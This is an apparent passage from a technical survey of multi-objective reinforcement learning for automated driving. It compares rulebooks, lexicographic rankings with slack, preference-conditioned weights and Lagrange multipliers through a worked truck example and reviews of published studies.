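The third task was driving through an intersection in dense traffic, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. None of the algorithms, ranked or constrained, collided much less often than a car that acted at random, but they did learn to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithm still optimises the second goal when the first is too difficult. This is hardly reassuring for a car, because ranking collision avoidance first doesn't protect anyone if training fails on that goal.

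Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that algorithms based on constrained optimisation still trade higher goals against lower ones during training. Their alternative learns the goals one at a time, from the top, and then restricts the choice of actions. For n goals, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = ln c₁ + … + ln cₙ₋₁ + Qₙ(s, a)

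Each c is 1 if the action is close enough to the best for that goal, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so an acceptable action gets no penalty. The logarithm of 0 is treated as minus infinity, so no score on the lowest goal can make up for an unacceptable action. Rietz and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not cars. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also handles continuous actions, but it trains a single policy and searches for changes to the network that respect all the higher goals at once.

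### Rulebooks

Road traffic has many goals, and nobody has settled the order of all of them. Censi and colleagues therefore proposed the rulebook, a set of rules whose ranking may be incomplete. Each rule assigns a number to each possible course of events, including the movements of other road users. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation.

The measure of how badly a rule is broken determines what the car does when it has to break that rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues first consider a score of 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. They suggest instead measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they propose the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that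 a car that cannot avoid an impact will at least brake.

The rules form a preorder, so two rules may have equal rank or not be ranked against each other. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this is the lexicographic order.

An incomplete ranking of rules can leave some choices open. For example, a car that meets an obstacle in the road can stop behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or swing out across the lane marking by a shorter or longer path. The top rule is not to stay blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Between them are the rules to keep a safe distance from the obstacle and to stay in lane, which are not ranked against each other. Under this rulebook, stopping is the worst option, and the shorter swing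 is better than the longer one. The rulebook does not settle whether squeezing past is better than swinging out, so the manufacturer can decide.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference that a rulebook already contains:

- ranking two rules that had no ranking against each other;
- merging two rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum with positive weights;
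- adding a new rule below all the others.

A regulator could fix the upper part of a rulebook and let manufacturers add lower-ranked rules without overturning it. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse earlier preferences. For example, if a manufacturer ranked a speed limit above collision avoidance, the car could no longer exceed the limit to avoid a crash. Rankings can also be combined with weights, since goals of equal rank can still be weighted against each other.

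At the time, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. The team estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies the same kind of incomplete ranking to the rewards of a learned driving policy.

In one of the team's experiments, the ranking of collisions determines which vehicle the car hits. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it would need almost 13 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed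 with the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Under a strict ranking, the car would make this choice however much harder the impact was.

### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook ranks courses of events but does not steer a car. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that does. They sort eight rules into ranked classes, with no pair left unranked. The rules cover distances to pedestrians, parked vehicles and moving vehicles, staying on the road and in lane, smooth driving, and both a maximum and a minimum speed limit. At each moment, the violation of the maximum speed limit is

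max(0, (v − v_limit) / v_top)²

where v_top is the highest speed the vehicle can reach. The score for a drive is the square root of the average over time. A truck that held 86.5 km/h where the limit is 80, with a top speed of 90, would score 0.07.

The controller first looks for a smooth trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it stops requiring the lowest-ranked class of rules to be satisfied, penalises violations of that class instead, and tries again. If this also fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, then the two lowest together, and so on up the ranking. It relaxes a higher class only after relaxing every combination of lower classes has failed. The number of combinations doubles with each class, so a dozen classes would give 4,096. The method still uses weights, because the controller minimises a weighted sum of violations of the relaxed rules.

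The minimum speed limit ranks lowest, and it was the first rule the car broke in all three of the team's test scenarios. The required distances to other road users grow with speed, so the car could keep them only by slowing down. It never exceeded the maximum speed limit.

In the third scenario, the controller stopped the car behind a parked vehicle. Stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule, so it was the best result under the team's ranking. The researchers nevertheless thought it might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule and let the car drive round. Their ranking therefore did not fully match their preferences. A high-ranked rule against staying blocked, like the one Censi and colleagues use, would have expressed what they wanted.

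Xiao and colleagues also use the controller to audit recorded trajectories. It searches for a trajectory that does better under the same ranking, and if it finds one, the recorded trajectory fails. In the first scenario, a hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum speed limit, with a violation score of 0.682. The controller found a trajectory that violated that rule by only 0.539, so the hand-drawn one failed.

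The researchers acknowledge that this test is strict enough to reject almost any trajectory, because a trajectory fails if an alternative is even slightly better. In the third scenario, a drawn trajectory came a little too close to a moving vehicle, with a violation of 0.01. The alternative that beat it kept its distance but had a violation of 0.742 on the minimum speed limit. Because the ranking puts distance above speed, the large loss of speed could not outweigh the tiny gain in distance. The researchers suggest adding a provisional pass for cases that need a closer look.

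### The truck under a ranking

On the empty highway, a strict ranking keeps the truck at the speed limit more simply than a penalty for speeding does. If the limit ranks first, travel time second and energy third, all speeds up to 80 km/h tie on the first goal and the fastest of them wins on the second, so the truck drives at 80 km/h whatever the driver's time costs. A penalty has to rise with the driver's wage. If the driver cost 100 euros an hour instead of 50, the penalty needed to hold the truck at the limit would rise almost sixfold, from 0.59 to 3.4 cents per kilometre for each m/s of excess.

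The designer could also combine a ranking with a weighted sum by ranking the speed limit first and the total cost in euros second. The truck would then still drive at 80 km/h as long as the driver costs more than about 39.50 euros an hour. If the driver cost less, the truck would drive more slowly to save energy. In neither case would it drive faster than 80 km/h.

Ranking energy strictly above time leads to the absurd conclusion that the truck should drive as slowly as possible. In the truck's cost model, air drag falls with every reduction in speed, so a slower trip always uses less energy. At 10 km/h the 3,000 metres take 18 minutes and use 1.091 euros of electricity. At 5 km/h they take 36 minutes and use 1.082 euros. The second trip ranks higher, though it saves less than a cent, and an even slower trip would rank higher still.

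Slack prevents this. The lowest conceivable energy cost is that of rolling resistance alone, about 1.08 euros. If the designer tolerates a certain amount above it, the truck can spend that amount on air drag and choose the fastest speed it can afford:

| Slack on energy (€) | Chosen speed | Time for 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 km/h | 367 s |
| 0.25 | 46 km/h | 232 s |
| 0.50 | 66 km/h | 164 s |
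| 0.74 | 80 km/h | 135 s |

When the speed limit is ranked above energy, increasing the slack beyond a certain point has no effect. Below that point, the slack determines the truck's speed, just as a weight would. A designer who wants the truck to drive at a sensible speed has to know roughly how much slack produces it.

Slack also makes the choice depend on options that the truck would never take. Suppose the slack is 0.50 euros and the highway gets a minimum speed of 50 km/h. This rule should not affect the truck, which was already driving at 66 km/h, but it raises the lowest available energy cost from 1.08 to 1.37 euros. Because the slack is now added to this higher cost, the truck speeds up to the upper limit of 80 km/h. Without that limit, it would reach 83 km/h.

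A threshold avoids this problem. The designer can treat any energy cost up to 1.82 euros as good enough, so that all speeds up to 80 km/h rank equally on energy and travel time decides between them. The minimum speed then does not affect the choice. But because the threshold is fixed, the truck would have to slow down in a strong headwind to stay within 1.82 euros, and if the wind were strong enough, no speed would meet the threshold.

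The same devices answer the objection that a truck would never leave the depot if safety were ranked first. A rulebook planner compares predicted courses of events. Many of these contain no collision, so they tie on safety and the planner chooses among them using the lower-ranked goals. The tolerance for risk is then set in the prediction, where someone has to decide how unlikely a collision must be before the planner ignores it. A learned policy can instead be given slack on the probability of a crash. The best possible value is zero, which a parked truck achieves, so a slack of one crash in a million trips admits every policy that crashes no more often than that.

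Among the admitted policies, however, safety no longer affects the choice. Suppose two of them obey the speed limit, and one crashes once in ten million trips while the other crashes once in a million but arrives a second earlier. The truck will follow the second. Slack gets the truck moving by allowing any added risk up to a cap in exchange for a faster trip.

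## Weights that change with traffic, user or training stage

A weighted sum and a strict ranking both fix the balance between goals before the vehicle sets out, but some designers let the balance vary. Saving a minute matters more when a truck is running late than when it is early, and driving past a school requires more caution than driving on an empty highway. Passengers also want different things from a car, and speed settings in some cars on sale already give them a limited choice.

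In the truck's cost model, the cheapest speed is proportional to the cube root of the weight on driver cost. Halving that weight for a truck running early lowers the cheapest speed from 87 to 69 km/h. Doubling it for a truck running late raises the cheapest speed to 109 km/h, so the truck would drive at its top speed of 90 km/h. Doubling the electricity price has the same effect on speed as halving the weight on driver cost.

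A car can change how it drives without a change in weights. If the weights are correct, a weighted sum already makes the car slow down beside a school, because a collision is more likely there. If the designer also raised the weight on safety near schools, the car would give up more time there than elsewhere to avoid the same risk, which supporters of fixed weights consider wasteful. Lateness does justify changing the weight on travel time, because it changes how much a minute is worth.

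But most rewards measure risk crudely. A penalty based on the time to collision with the vehicle ahead does not account for a child hidden behind a parked van, and a higher weight on caution can partly make up for this. Part of the reason to make weights depend on traffic is therefore that the reward measures risk poorly.

Designers vary the weights in three main ways. A preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as input, so the operator can change them after training. Other systems calculate the weights from current traffic. In constrained learning, the training algorithm adjusts the weight on a limit until the policy stays within that limit.

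### One policy for many sets of weights

Pathare and colleagues keep three scores separate in their truck study. The safety score combines the revenue on arrival with the collision penalty, and the other two are the driver cost and the energy cost. The operator's preference is a set of three weights that add up to one. The policy network receives these weights along with its observations of the traffic.

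For each of the eight possible actions, the network produces three numbers, one per goal. The weights combine these into a single number, which determines how likely the truck is to take that action. A second network, the critic, predicts the return on each goal separately.

The policy cannot train on every set of weights, so the algorithm looks for those where more training could help most. Suppose it has found only two policies for the empty highway, one that drives at 60 km/h and one at 90, and that only driver cost and energy cost count. The two policies tie when driver cost has a weight of 0.385 and energy cost 0.615. The faster policy is better if driver cost has a higher weight than that, and the slower one is better if it has a lower weight.

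Such a tie is called a corner weight. The best speed for these weights is 74 km/h, which would lower the weighted cost by 4.8 cents. At a weight of 0.2 on driver cost, where the slower policy is clearly better, the best speed would save only 0.8 cents. The largest possible gain is always at a tie or at the edge of the permitted weights, so the algorithm needs to check only those weights.

In a real training run, the best achievable return is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it by combining its current policies, choosing in each situation the action to which any of them assigns the highest probability. It then trains for 10,000 steps, using the most promising corner weight for about half of the experience and earlier weights for the rest, so that the network keeps what it has learned. Full training has 100 such rounds.

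A separate filter restricts lane changes, whatever the weights. The truck takes four seconds to change lanes. The gap to the vehicle ahead must remain large enough until the truck has left its lane. In the new lane, the gaps in front and behind must be large enough when the truck enters, and the gap in front must still be large enough when the lane change ends. The required gap grows with speed and how fast the gap is closing. If any condition fails, the filter reduces the probability of that lane change to practically zero.

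### Fast trucks and trucks that never arrive

Pathare and colleagues tested the policy with 500 sets of weights, driving five times with each. They did this on an empty road, in medium traffic (15 vehicles per kilometre) and in heavy traffic (30 per kilometre). They discarded every set of weights that led to a collision and plotted the Pareto front of driver cost and energy cost for the rest. Each point on the front is the policy's behaviour under one set of weights:

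| Traffic | Points on the front | Never arrived | Sometimes arrived | Always arrived | Average speed if always arrived | Total cost if always arrived (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 69–83 km/h | 3.74–4.15 |
| Medium | 22 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 70–80 km/h | 3.90–4.02 |
| Heavy | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 66–74 km/h | 3.77–3.81 |

The weights change how the truck drives, though heavy traffic narrows the choice by ruling out the higher speeds. On the empty road, two of the points have average speeds of almost 83 km/h. If the limit were 80 km/h, whether the truck obeyed it would depend on the operator's weights.

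The fastest settings also waste energy. At the highest average speed, the truck used 2.35 euros of electricity, compared with 1.87 euros for a truck holding a constant speed at that average. Pathare and colleagues suggest that small fluctuations in speed are partly responsible, because energy use per second rises with the cube of speed.

The trucks that never arrived averaged between 1.4 and 2.1 m/s and covered less than 400 of the 3,000 metres before the 200-step limit ended the drive. They are on the front because they used less energy than trucks under any other setting. Their total cost of about 3 euros is also lower than that of any completed trip, because the step limit caps the driver cost at about 2.80 euros.

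Only the revenue on arrival makes driving worthwhile, and this revenue is part of the safety score, so an operator who lowers the weight on safety also lowers the reward for delivering the load. If driver cost and energy cost have equal weights and later rewards are not discounted, standing still scores better than driving once the weight on safety falls below about a fifth of either cost's weight. Discounting raises this threshold because the revenue comes only at the end.

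The fronts are weak evidence about crash risk. A truck that crashed in 45 per cent of its drives would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing five drives without a collision, so some of the 500 sets of weights could pass by luck.

The team also trained a version without the lane-change filter, in medium traffic and for half as many steps. This version produced fewer collision-free points on the front, and those with high success rates had higher costs. This suggests the filter helps training as well as safety, but the team does not report crash rates for either version.

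### Whether behaviour follows the weights

A preference-conditioned policy is useful only if changing the weights changes its behaviour in the intended way. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that the usual measures don't test this. For each set of weights, one of these measures, expected utility, counts the best result the policy produced under any weights, so a policy could score well while ignoring the weights it is given.

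The truck study reports both expected utility and the average result under the weights the policy actually received. After 500,000 steps, expected utility was 0.34 and the average result was −0.30, in weighted euros. The average result varied widely between runs, by about 0.38 either way, but the gap suggests that an operator who sets the weights to match their real priorities may get worse driving than one who tries several settings and keeps the best. For an older baseline algorithm, the average result was −22.7. Driver and energy costs alone could not produce such a low figure, so collisions must have contributed.

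de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a direct test, which checks whether the return on a goal rises as its weight rises. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz ran a similar check in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*. Their car drives in CARLA using a camera image in which every pixel carries a label such as road or vehicle. Passengers set four weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, and can change them during the drive.

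A fixed core reward covers progress along the route, collisions, lane keeping and the speed limit, and the passenger cannot change it. The speed style adds a reward for driving at a target speed based on the limit, so it gives no extra reward for exceeding that target. The aggressive style rewards hard acceleration and sharp turning.

During training, the weights change at random from drive to drive. The algorithm also reuses recorded experience as if other weights had applied. It penalises the critic when the vector of predicted returns points in a different direction from the weight vector.

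In 480 test drives, a higher weight on speed made the car faster, and a higher weight on comfort made it slower and smoother. A higher weight on aggressiveness increased acceleration and jerk. A higher weight on efficiency reduced acceleration but left the average speed unchanged, whereas in the truck's cost model, saving energy means driving more slowly. The results differ because the efficiency score rewards speed as well as light use of the throttle.

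The car was better at following the passenger's style than at driving. It completed only 57 per cent of the route on average, with a mean driving score of 42 out of 100, across ten trained policies, seven routes and 540 sets of weights. It also ignored traffic lights. Surmann and colleagues average the collision rates over all styles, so their figures do not show whether the aggressive style causes more crashes despite the fixed core.

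### Weights chosen from the traffic

An operator can set weights before a trip but can hardly adjust them at every junction. *HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make these adjustments. The planner has separate critics for goals such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The language model receives a description of the traffic and proposes a weight for each critic, with the weights adding up to one.

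These weights determine how much each critic counts when the training algorithm updates the policy. They do not directly control the car. The policy also receives 13 numbers from the language model that describe the type of scene and the position of important road users.

Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, answered without inventing content in only 58 per cent of driving-related tasks. To stabilise the weights, their system searches a collection of traffic rules and technical standards for the three most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If the language model doesn't answer in time, the system reuses the weights from the most similar earlier situation.

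In overtaking tests in CARLA, the planner succeeded in 99 per cent of drives in light traffic and 87 per cent in heavy traffic. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in 80 and 62 per cent. In more dangerous scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, the planner collided in about a third of drives, compared with 44 per cent for VLM-RL, a method that derives its rewards from a model trained on images and text.

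These results do not show that changing the weights made the car safer, because the planner also receives scene descriptions that the plain PPO policy lacks, and Chen and colleagues did not test the same planner with fixed weights. When they removed the module that steadies the weights, the success rate in one medium-traffic scenario was 48 per cent. The best version in that comparison reached 54 per cent, but in their main results they report 69 per cent for the full planner in what appears to be the same scenario, so it is hard to tell how much the module contributes.

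A designer can also train a second network to choose weights for an existing preference-conditioned policy. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that carries loose objects. The second network changes the weights less often than the robot moves its legs, and its training penalises abrupt changes. A truck would need similar damping, or small changes in traffic might make it alternate between fast and slow driving.

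The second network also needs a goal of its own. In *EvaDrive* (2025), a driving model left free to learn its weights favoured goals that were easy to improve, such as comfort, at the expense of safety.

### A price that adjusts itself

When a designer caps speeding instead of pricing it, the training algorithm can look for the price that keeps the policy within the cap. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The policy maximises

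J_R − λ · (J_C − d)

J_R is the expected return on the main goal, J_C the expected amount of the capped behaviour and d the cap. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C − d))

The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls while the policy stays below it, but never drops below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

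The truck example shows the rule at work. Suppose the cap on speeding is zero, and J_C is the average excess over 80 km/h, in m/s. The price starts at zero and rises by 0.2 cents per kilometre for each m/s of excess. If the truck adopts the cheapest speed after every price change, the first five rounds are:

| Round | Price (cents per km for each m/s of excess) | Truck's speed | Excess (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
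| 1 | 0 | 86.5 km/h | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 82.4 km/h | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 81.0 km/h | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 80.4 km/h | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 80.2 km/h | 0.05 |

The price approaches 0.59 cents, the threshold that holds the truck at the limit. The designer doesn't have to calculate this threshold, and if the driver's wage doubled, retraining would find the new, higher threshold. With a step twice as large, the price would jump above the threshold in the second round and stay there, because the algorithm doesn't lower the price when the truck never speeds.

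If the cap were 0.1 m/s instead of zero, the truck would use all of it and drive at 80.4 km/h. The cap applies to an average, so it would also allow the truck to cover 165 metres at 86.5 km/h and the rest at the limit, even if those 165 metres led past a school. Some researchers therefore let the multiplier depend on the situation, as *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies the idea to automated driving. There, a multiplier of zero means the situation is safe, and a very large one means the car can no longer meet the constraint.

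In practice, the policy improves only a little between multiplier updates, so the multiplier may keep rising after the policy has started to slow down, and the policy then overcorrects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error, and notes that adding terms for the current error and its rate of change reduces the swings. In a vehicle-control test in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), fast-growing multipliers destabilised two standard algorithms, although the comparison used only one random seed.

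### Multipliers in driving studies

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, used multipliers to teach lane keeping to a Duckiebot, a small robot car with a camera. The policy maximises the distance travelled, with caps of five centimetres on the average distance from the lane centre and 0.02 on collisions per drive. (The update rule in their paper has a minus sign where the rule above has a plus, presumably by mistake, since the price would then fall while the robot breaks the cap.)

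In simulation, the version that chooses from a list of actions had 0.17 collisions per drive, compared with 0.38 for a similar policy with fixed weights. The version with continuous steering had 0.05, compared with 0.34. Both also travelled further than their fixed-weight counterparts. But neither met the cap of 0.02 collisions per drive, and only the continuous-steering version met the cap on lane position.

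*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested multipliers at a simulated junction in CARLA. A cyclist runs a red light while one car follows a metre behind the test vehicle and another drives alongside. For each of these road users, the policy has one cap on collisions and one on risk. The constraints can conflict because braking for the cyclist makes the car behind more likely to hit the test vehicle. The adjustments for the two constraints may then cancel out, so that the policy learns from neither.

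To fix this, the team scales each constraint's multiplier by a second weight between 0 and 1, which rises when that constraint is urgent. This weight depends on the current violation, the multiplier and a fixed priority, which is highest for the cyclist. With equal multipliers and equal violations, the odds that the algorithm treats the cyclist's constraint as critical are 4.5 times those for the car alongside and 7.4 times those for the car behind. The method therefore includes a soft ranking of road users. It changes the weights only during training, and the finished policy doesn't use them.

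| Method | Drives with a collision | Average speed | Time to goal | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 44% | 14.2 km/h | 14.7 s | 4.0 m/s³ |
| PPO with multipliers | 23% | 11.2 km/h | 17.9 s | 3.3 m/s³ |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 13.3 km/h | 16.9 s | 4.7 m/s³ |

BAP-SRL was the safest method in the comparison and faster than PPO with ordinary multipliers, but it gave the roughest ride. One earlier way of handling conflicts between multipliers led to collisions in 46 per cent of drives, slightly more than with no constraints.

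Here too, the best policy was far from meeting its caps. A collision counts as 50 points and each road user's collision cap is 0.1, which, without discounting, allows one collision per road user in 500 drives. BAP-SRL collided in one drive in eleven. A multiplier can raise the penalty for violations until training ends, but it does not guarantee that the finished policy meets the caps, which may be impossible in traffic this hostile.

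If no policy can satisfy two constraints together, penalizing violations of both equally can produce a policy that violates both. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) shows this with a toy car that learns from recorded driving. One constraint limits acceleration and braking, and the other protects pedestrians. When both carried the same penalty, the car fully satisfied neither. When the researchers ranked pedestrian safety first, the car hit nobody and exceeded the acceleration limit only as far as necessary.

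### Keeping safety out of the adjustable part

Some designers, such as Surmann and colleagues, let users adjust speed and comfort but not safety. One reason is that a passenger in a hurry can reasonably accept a rougher ride, but not a higher risk on behalf of pedestrians.

A low weight on safety can also reward crashing. In the truck study, a collision ends the drive and stops all further costs. If the weight on safety is less than about 0.3 per cent of the weight on driver cost, crashing immediately scores better than standing still until time runs out. Pathare and colleagues excluded settings that led to collisions from their fronts because an early crash makes a drive's costs misleadingly low.

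There are several ways to stop the weights from compromising safety. The truck's lane-change filter removes dangerous actions, though it doesn't prevent the truck from following too closely or driving too fast. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so a zero on any of them makes the product zero. Another part of the reward adapts to the scene, using descriptions of dangerous and ideal situations from a model that processes images and text. Because *DriveMind* adds this part to the product, a car that scores zero on lane position can still earn reward, so the multiplication is a weaker safeguard than a filter.

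A fixed penalty also protects safety only if it is large enough for every setting the user can choose. For the truck, a speeding penalty just above 0.59 cents per kilometre for each m/s is enough when driver cost and energy cost both have a weight of one. If an operator sets the energy weight to zero, the main incentive to slow down disappears, and the penalty needed to hold the truck at 80 km/h rises to 2.8 cents.

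If both weights must lie between zero and one, this is the worst case, and any penalty above 2.8 cents keeps the truck within the speed limit whatever weights the operator chooses. The designer could also extend the filter to block any increase in the desired speed beyond 80 km/h, which would work without a penalty.

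## Whether weights can stand in for a ranking

In the truck example, a large enough speeding penalty has the same effect as ranking the speed limit first. This doesn't always work, so the choice between weights and rankings is more than a matter of notation. Whether it works depends on how small a violation can be, and on whether the designer needs the weights to reproduce only the ranking's best policy or its order of all policies.

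### When a large weight is enough

Suppose a designer wants to rank compliance above travel time, counts speeding in whole seconds, and knows that no two trips differ by more than 600 seconds. The score to minimise is

W · (seconds of speeding) + (seconds of travel time)

If one trip involves less speeding than another, the difference is at least one second, which is worth at least W. The trip with less speeding can lose at most 600 on travel time, so it always scores better if W is above 600. If two trips tie on speeding, the one with the shorter travel time scores better. With any W above 600, the weighted sum therefore orders all trips exactly as the ranking does.

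Each added goal makes the weights larger. Suppose energy cost is the third goal, measured in whole cents, and varies by at most 200 cents. Travel time then needs a weight of 201. Speeding needs a weight of 120,801, because a trip could lose up to 600 · 201 + 200 = 120,800 points on the two lower goals.

Planners in other fields use the same method. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) ranks completed work above routing costs and adds 1 to the calculated weight to make the order strict. For m goals, *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard weight of B^(m−i) for the i-th goal, where B is a sufficiently large constant. In its tests, B = 2 was enough for every problem the solver finished in time, so the weight needed can be far below the worst-case bound.

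Halder and colleagues apply the idea to driving. Their planner rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important goal in the leading binary digits. For example, if travel time takes the last ten digits and speeding takes the digits just before them, speeding has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 relative to travel time. Because of the rounding, the planner treats violations within the same level as equal.

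### Violations of any size

If speeding can be arbitrarily brief, no finite weight reproduces the ranking. For any weight W on each second of speeding, a trip that speeds for less than 1/W seconds and arrives a second earlier scores better than a fully legal one.

Averaging over drives causes the same problem even when speeding is measured in whole seconds. A policy that speeds for one second in one of every 1,000 drives averages 0.001 seconds of speeding per drive. With a weight of 601, this adds about 0.6 to its score, so the policy still scores better than one that never speeds but takes a second longer. Preventing this for time savings of up to 600 seconds would require a weight above 600,000, and rarer speeding would require an even larger weight.

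More complicated formulas don't help either. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can turn a lexicographic order of two continuous quantities into a single number. The standard argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose such a function exists, and take any amount of speeding, such as 1.3 seconds. The fastest trip with that much speeding must score better than the slowest, so the two scores mark off an interval.
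2. The intervals for different amounts of speeding cannot overlap, because every trip with less speeding must beat every trip with more.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each amount of speeding would have a fraction of its own.
4. There are only as many fractions as whole numbers, but there are more amounts of speeding than that. The function therefore cannot exist.

In *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli argue that this has no practical effect because computers store numbers with limited precision. That is true in principle. If the computer records speeding to the nearest millionth of a second, a weight just above 600 million is enough, but a weight that large causes other problems.

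Mathematicians have also extended scores to express a ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* recounts that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the expected-utility axioms except continuity correspond to lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) keeps the weighted sum but allows each weight to be infinitesimal relative to the one above it, so the sum is exactly equivalent to the ranking. According to Penlington and colleagues, algorithms that calculate directly with such weights have so far handled only linear and mixed-integer problems.

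### The same best policy or the same order

A weighted sum can have the same best policy as a ranking and still order the other policies differently. Suppose the designer of the truck on the empty highway ranks time spent speeding first and travel time second. At its top speed of 90 km/h, the truck takes 120 seconds instead of 135, so it saves 15/120 = 0.125 seconds for each second of speeding. Speeds between 80 and 90 km/h save less per second. Any weight on speeding time above 0.125, relative to travel time, therefore makes 80 km/h the best speed, as the ranking does, even though the truck could speed for an arbitrarily short time.

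The difference also shows up between two worse policies. Under the first, a truck drives at 90 km/h for one second and at 80 km/h for the rest of the trip. Under the second, it drives at 40 km/h throughout. The ranking puts the second policy ahead because the truck never speeds. The slower trip takes 135 seconds longer, so a weighted sum puts it ahead only if the weight on speeding exceeds 135. If the truck under the first policy speeds for only a tenth of a second, the weight has to exceed 1,350. Because the speeding can be arbitrarily brief, no finite weight is large enough for every case.

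The results give fairly good support for using weights instead of a ranking when only the best policy is needed. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes as well known that a ranking and a weighted sum have the same optimal solutions in a linear program if the weights are far enough apart. Finding the best policy in a model with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, so suitable weights exist there too. In most of the earlier results, however, those weights depend on the numbers in the constraints, so weights that work for one problem may be too close together for another.

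In nonlinear problems, a suitable weight may not exist, even for the best policy. Whether one exists depends on how much the lower-ranked goal can gain per unit of violation of the higher-ranked one. With a squared speeding penalty, this ratio has no upper bound just above the limit, so no finite weight holds the truck at exactly 80 km/h.

A weighted sum cannot order all policies as a strict ranking does, except in degenerate cases, such as two goals that always order the policies identically. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this, and also proves that if any single reward orders all policies as a multi-objective task requires, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. If avoiding speeding ranks above saving travel time, a weight of zero on travel time leaves ties on speeding unbroken. With any weight above zero, a large enough time saving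 outweighs a small enough average violation, and such small violations always exist because a policy can choose its actions at random. The same negative result holds for a cap on one goal.

Skalse and Abate consider the order of policies more important than which policy is best, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly. If only the best policy mattered, the problem would be almost trivial. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under a reward of 0 for its own actions and −1 for all others, although a designer would already have to know the policy to write that reward.

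Their argument assumes that the designer wants the ranking to hold throughout. This is doubtful for the speed limit, since many operators would prefer a truck that speeds for one second to one that crawls along a highway at 40 km/h. It is more plausible for collisions, where a designer may want a half-trained policy that crashes less to rank above a faster one.

### A policy that no weights select

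Weights can also miss compromises. Suppose an operator can choose between three policies, each with a cost for time and a cost for energy. The last three columns show the weighted cost when the two weights add up to one:

| Policy | Time cost | Energy cost | Time weight 0.3 | Time weight 0.5 | Time weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
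| Slow | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

No policy dominates the middle one, so it lies on the Pareto front. Its weighted cost is 6 whatever the weights are. The fast policy has a lower weighted cost when the time weight is above 0.4, and the slow policy does when that weight is below 0.6. Every time weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the middle policy never has the lowest weighted cost. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) calls such points unsupported and notes that varying the weights may never reach them.

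A strict ranking also does not select the middle policy. It selects the fast policy if time comes first and the slow one if energy comes first. A ranking with slack can select the middle policy. If time comes first with a slack of 6, the fast and middle policies both qualify, and the ranking selects the middle one because it uses less energy.

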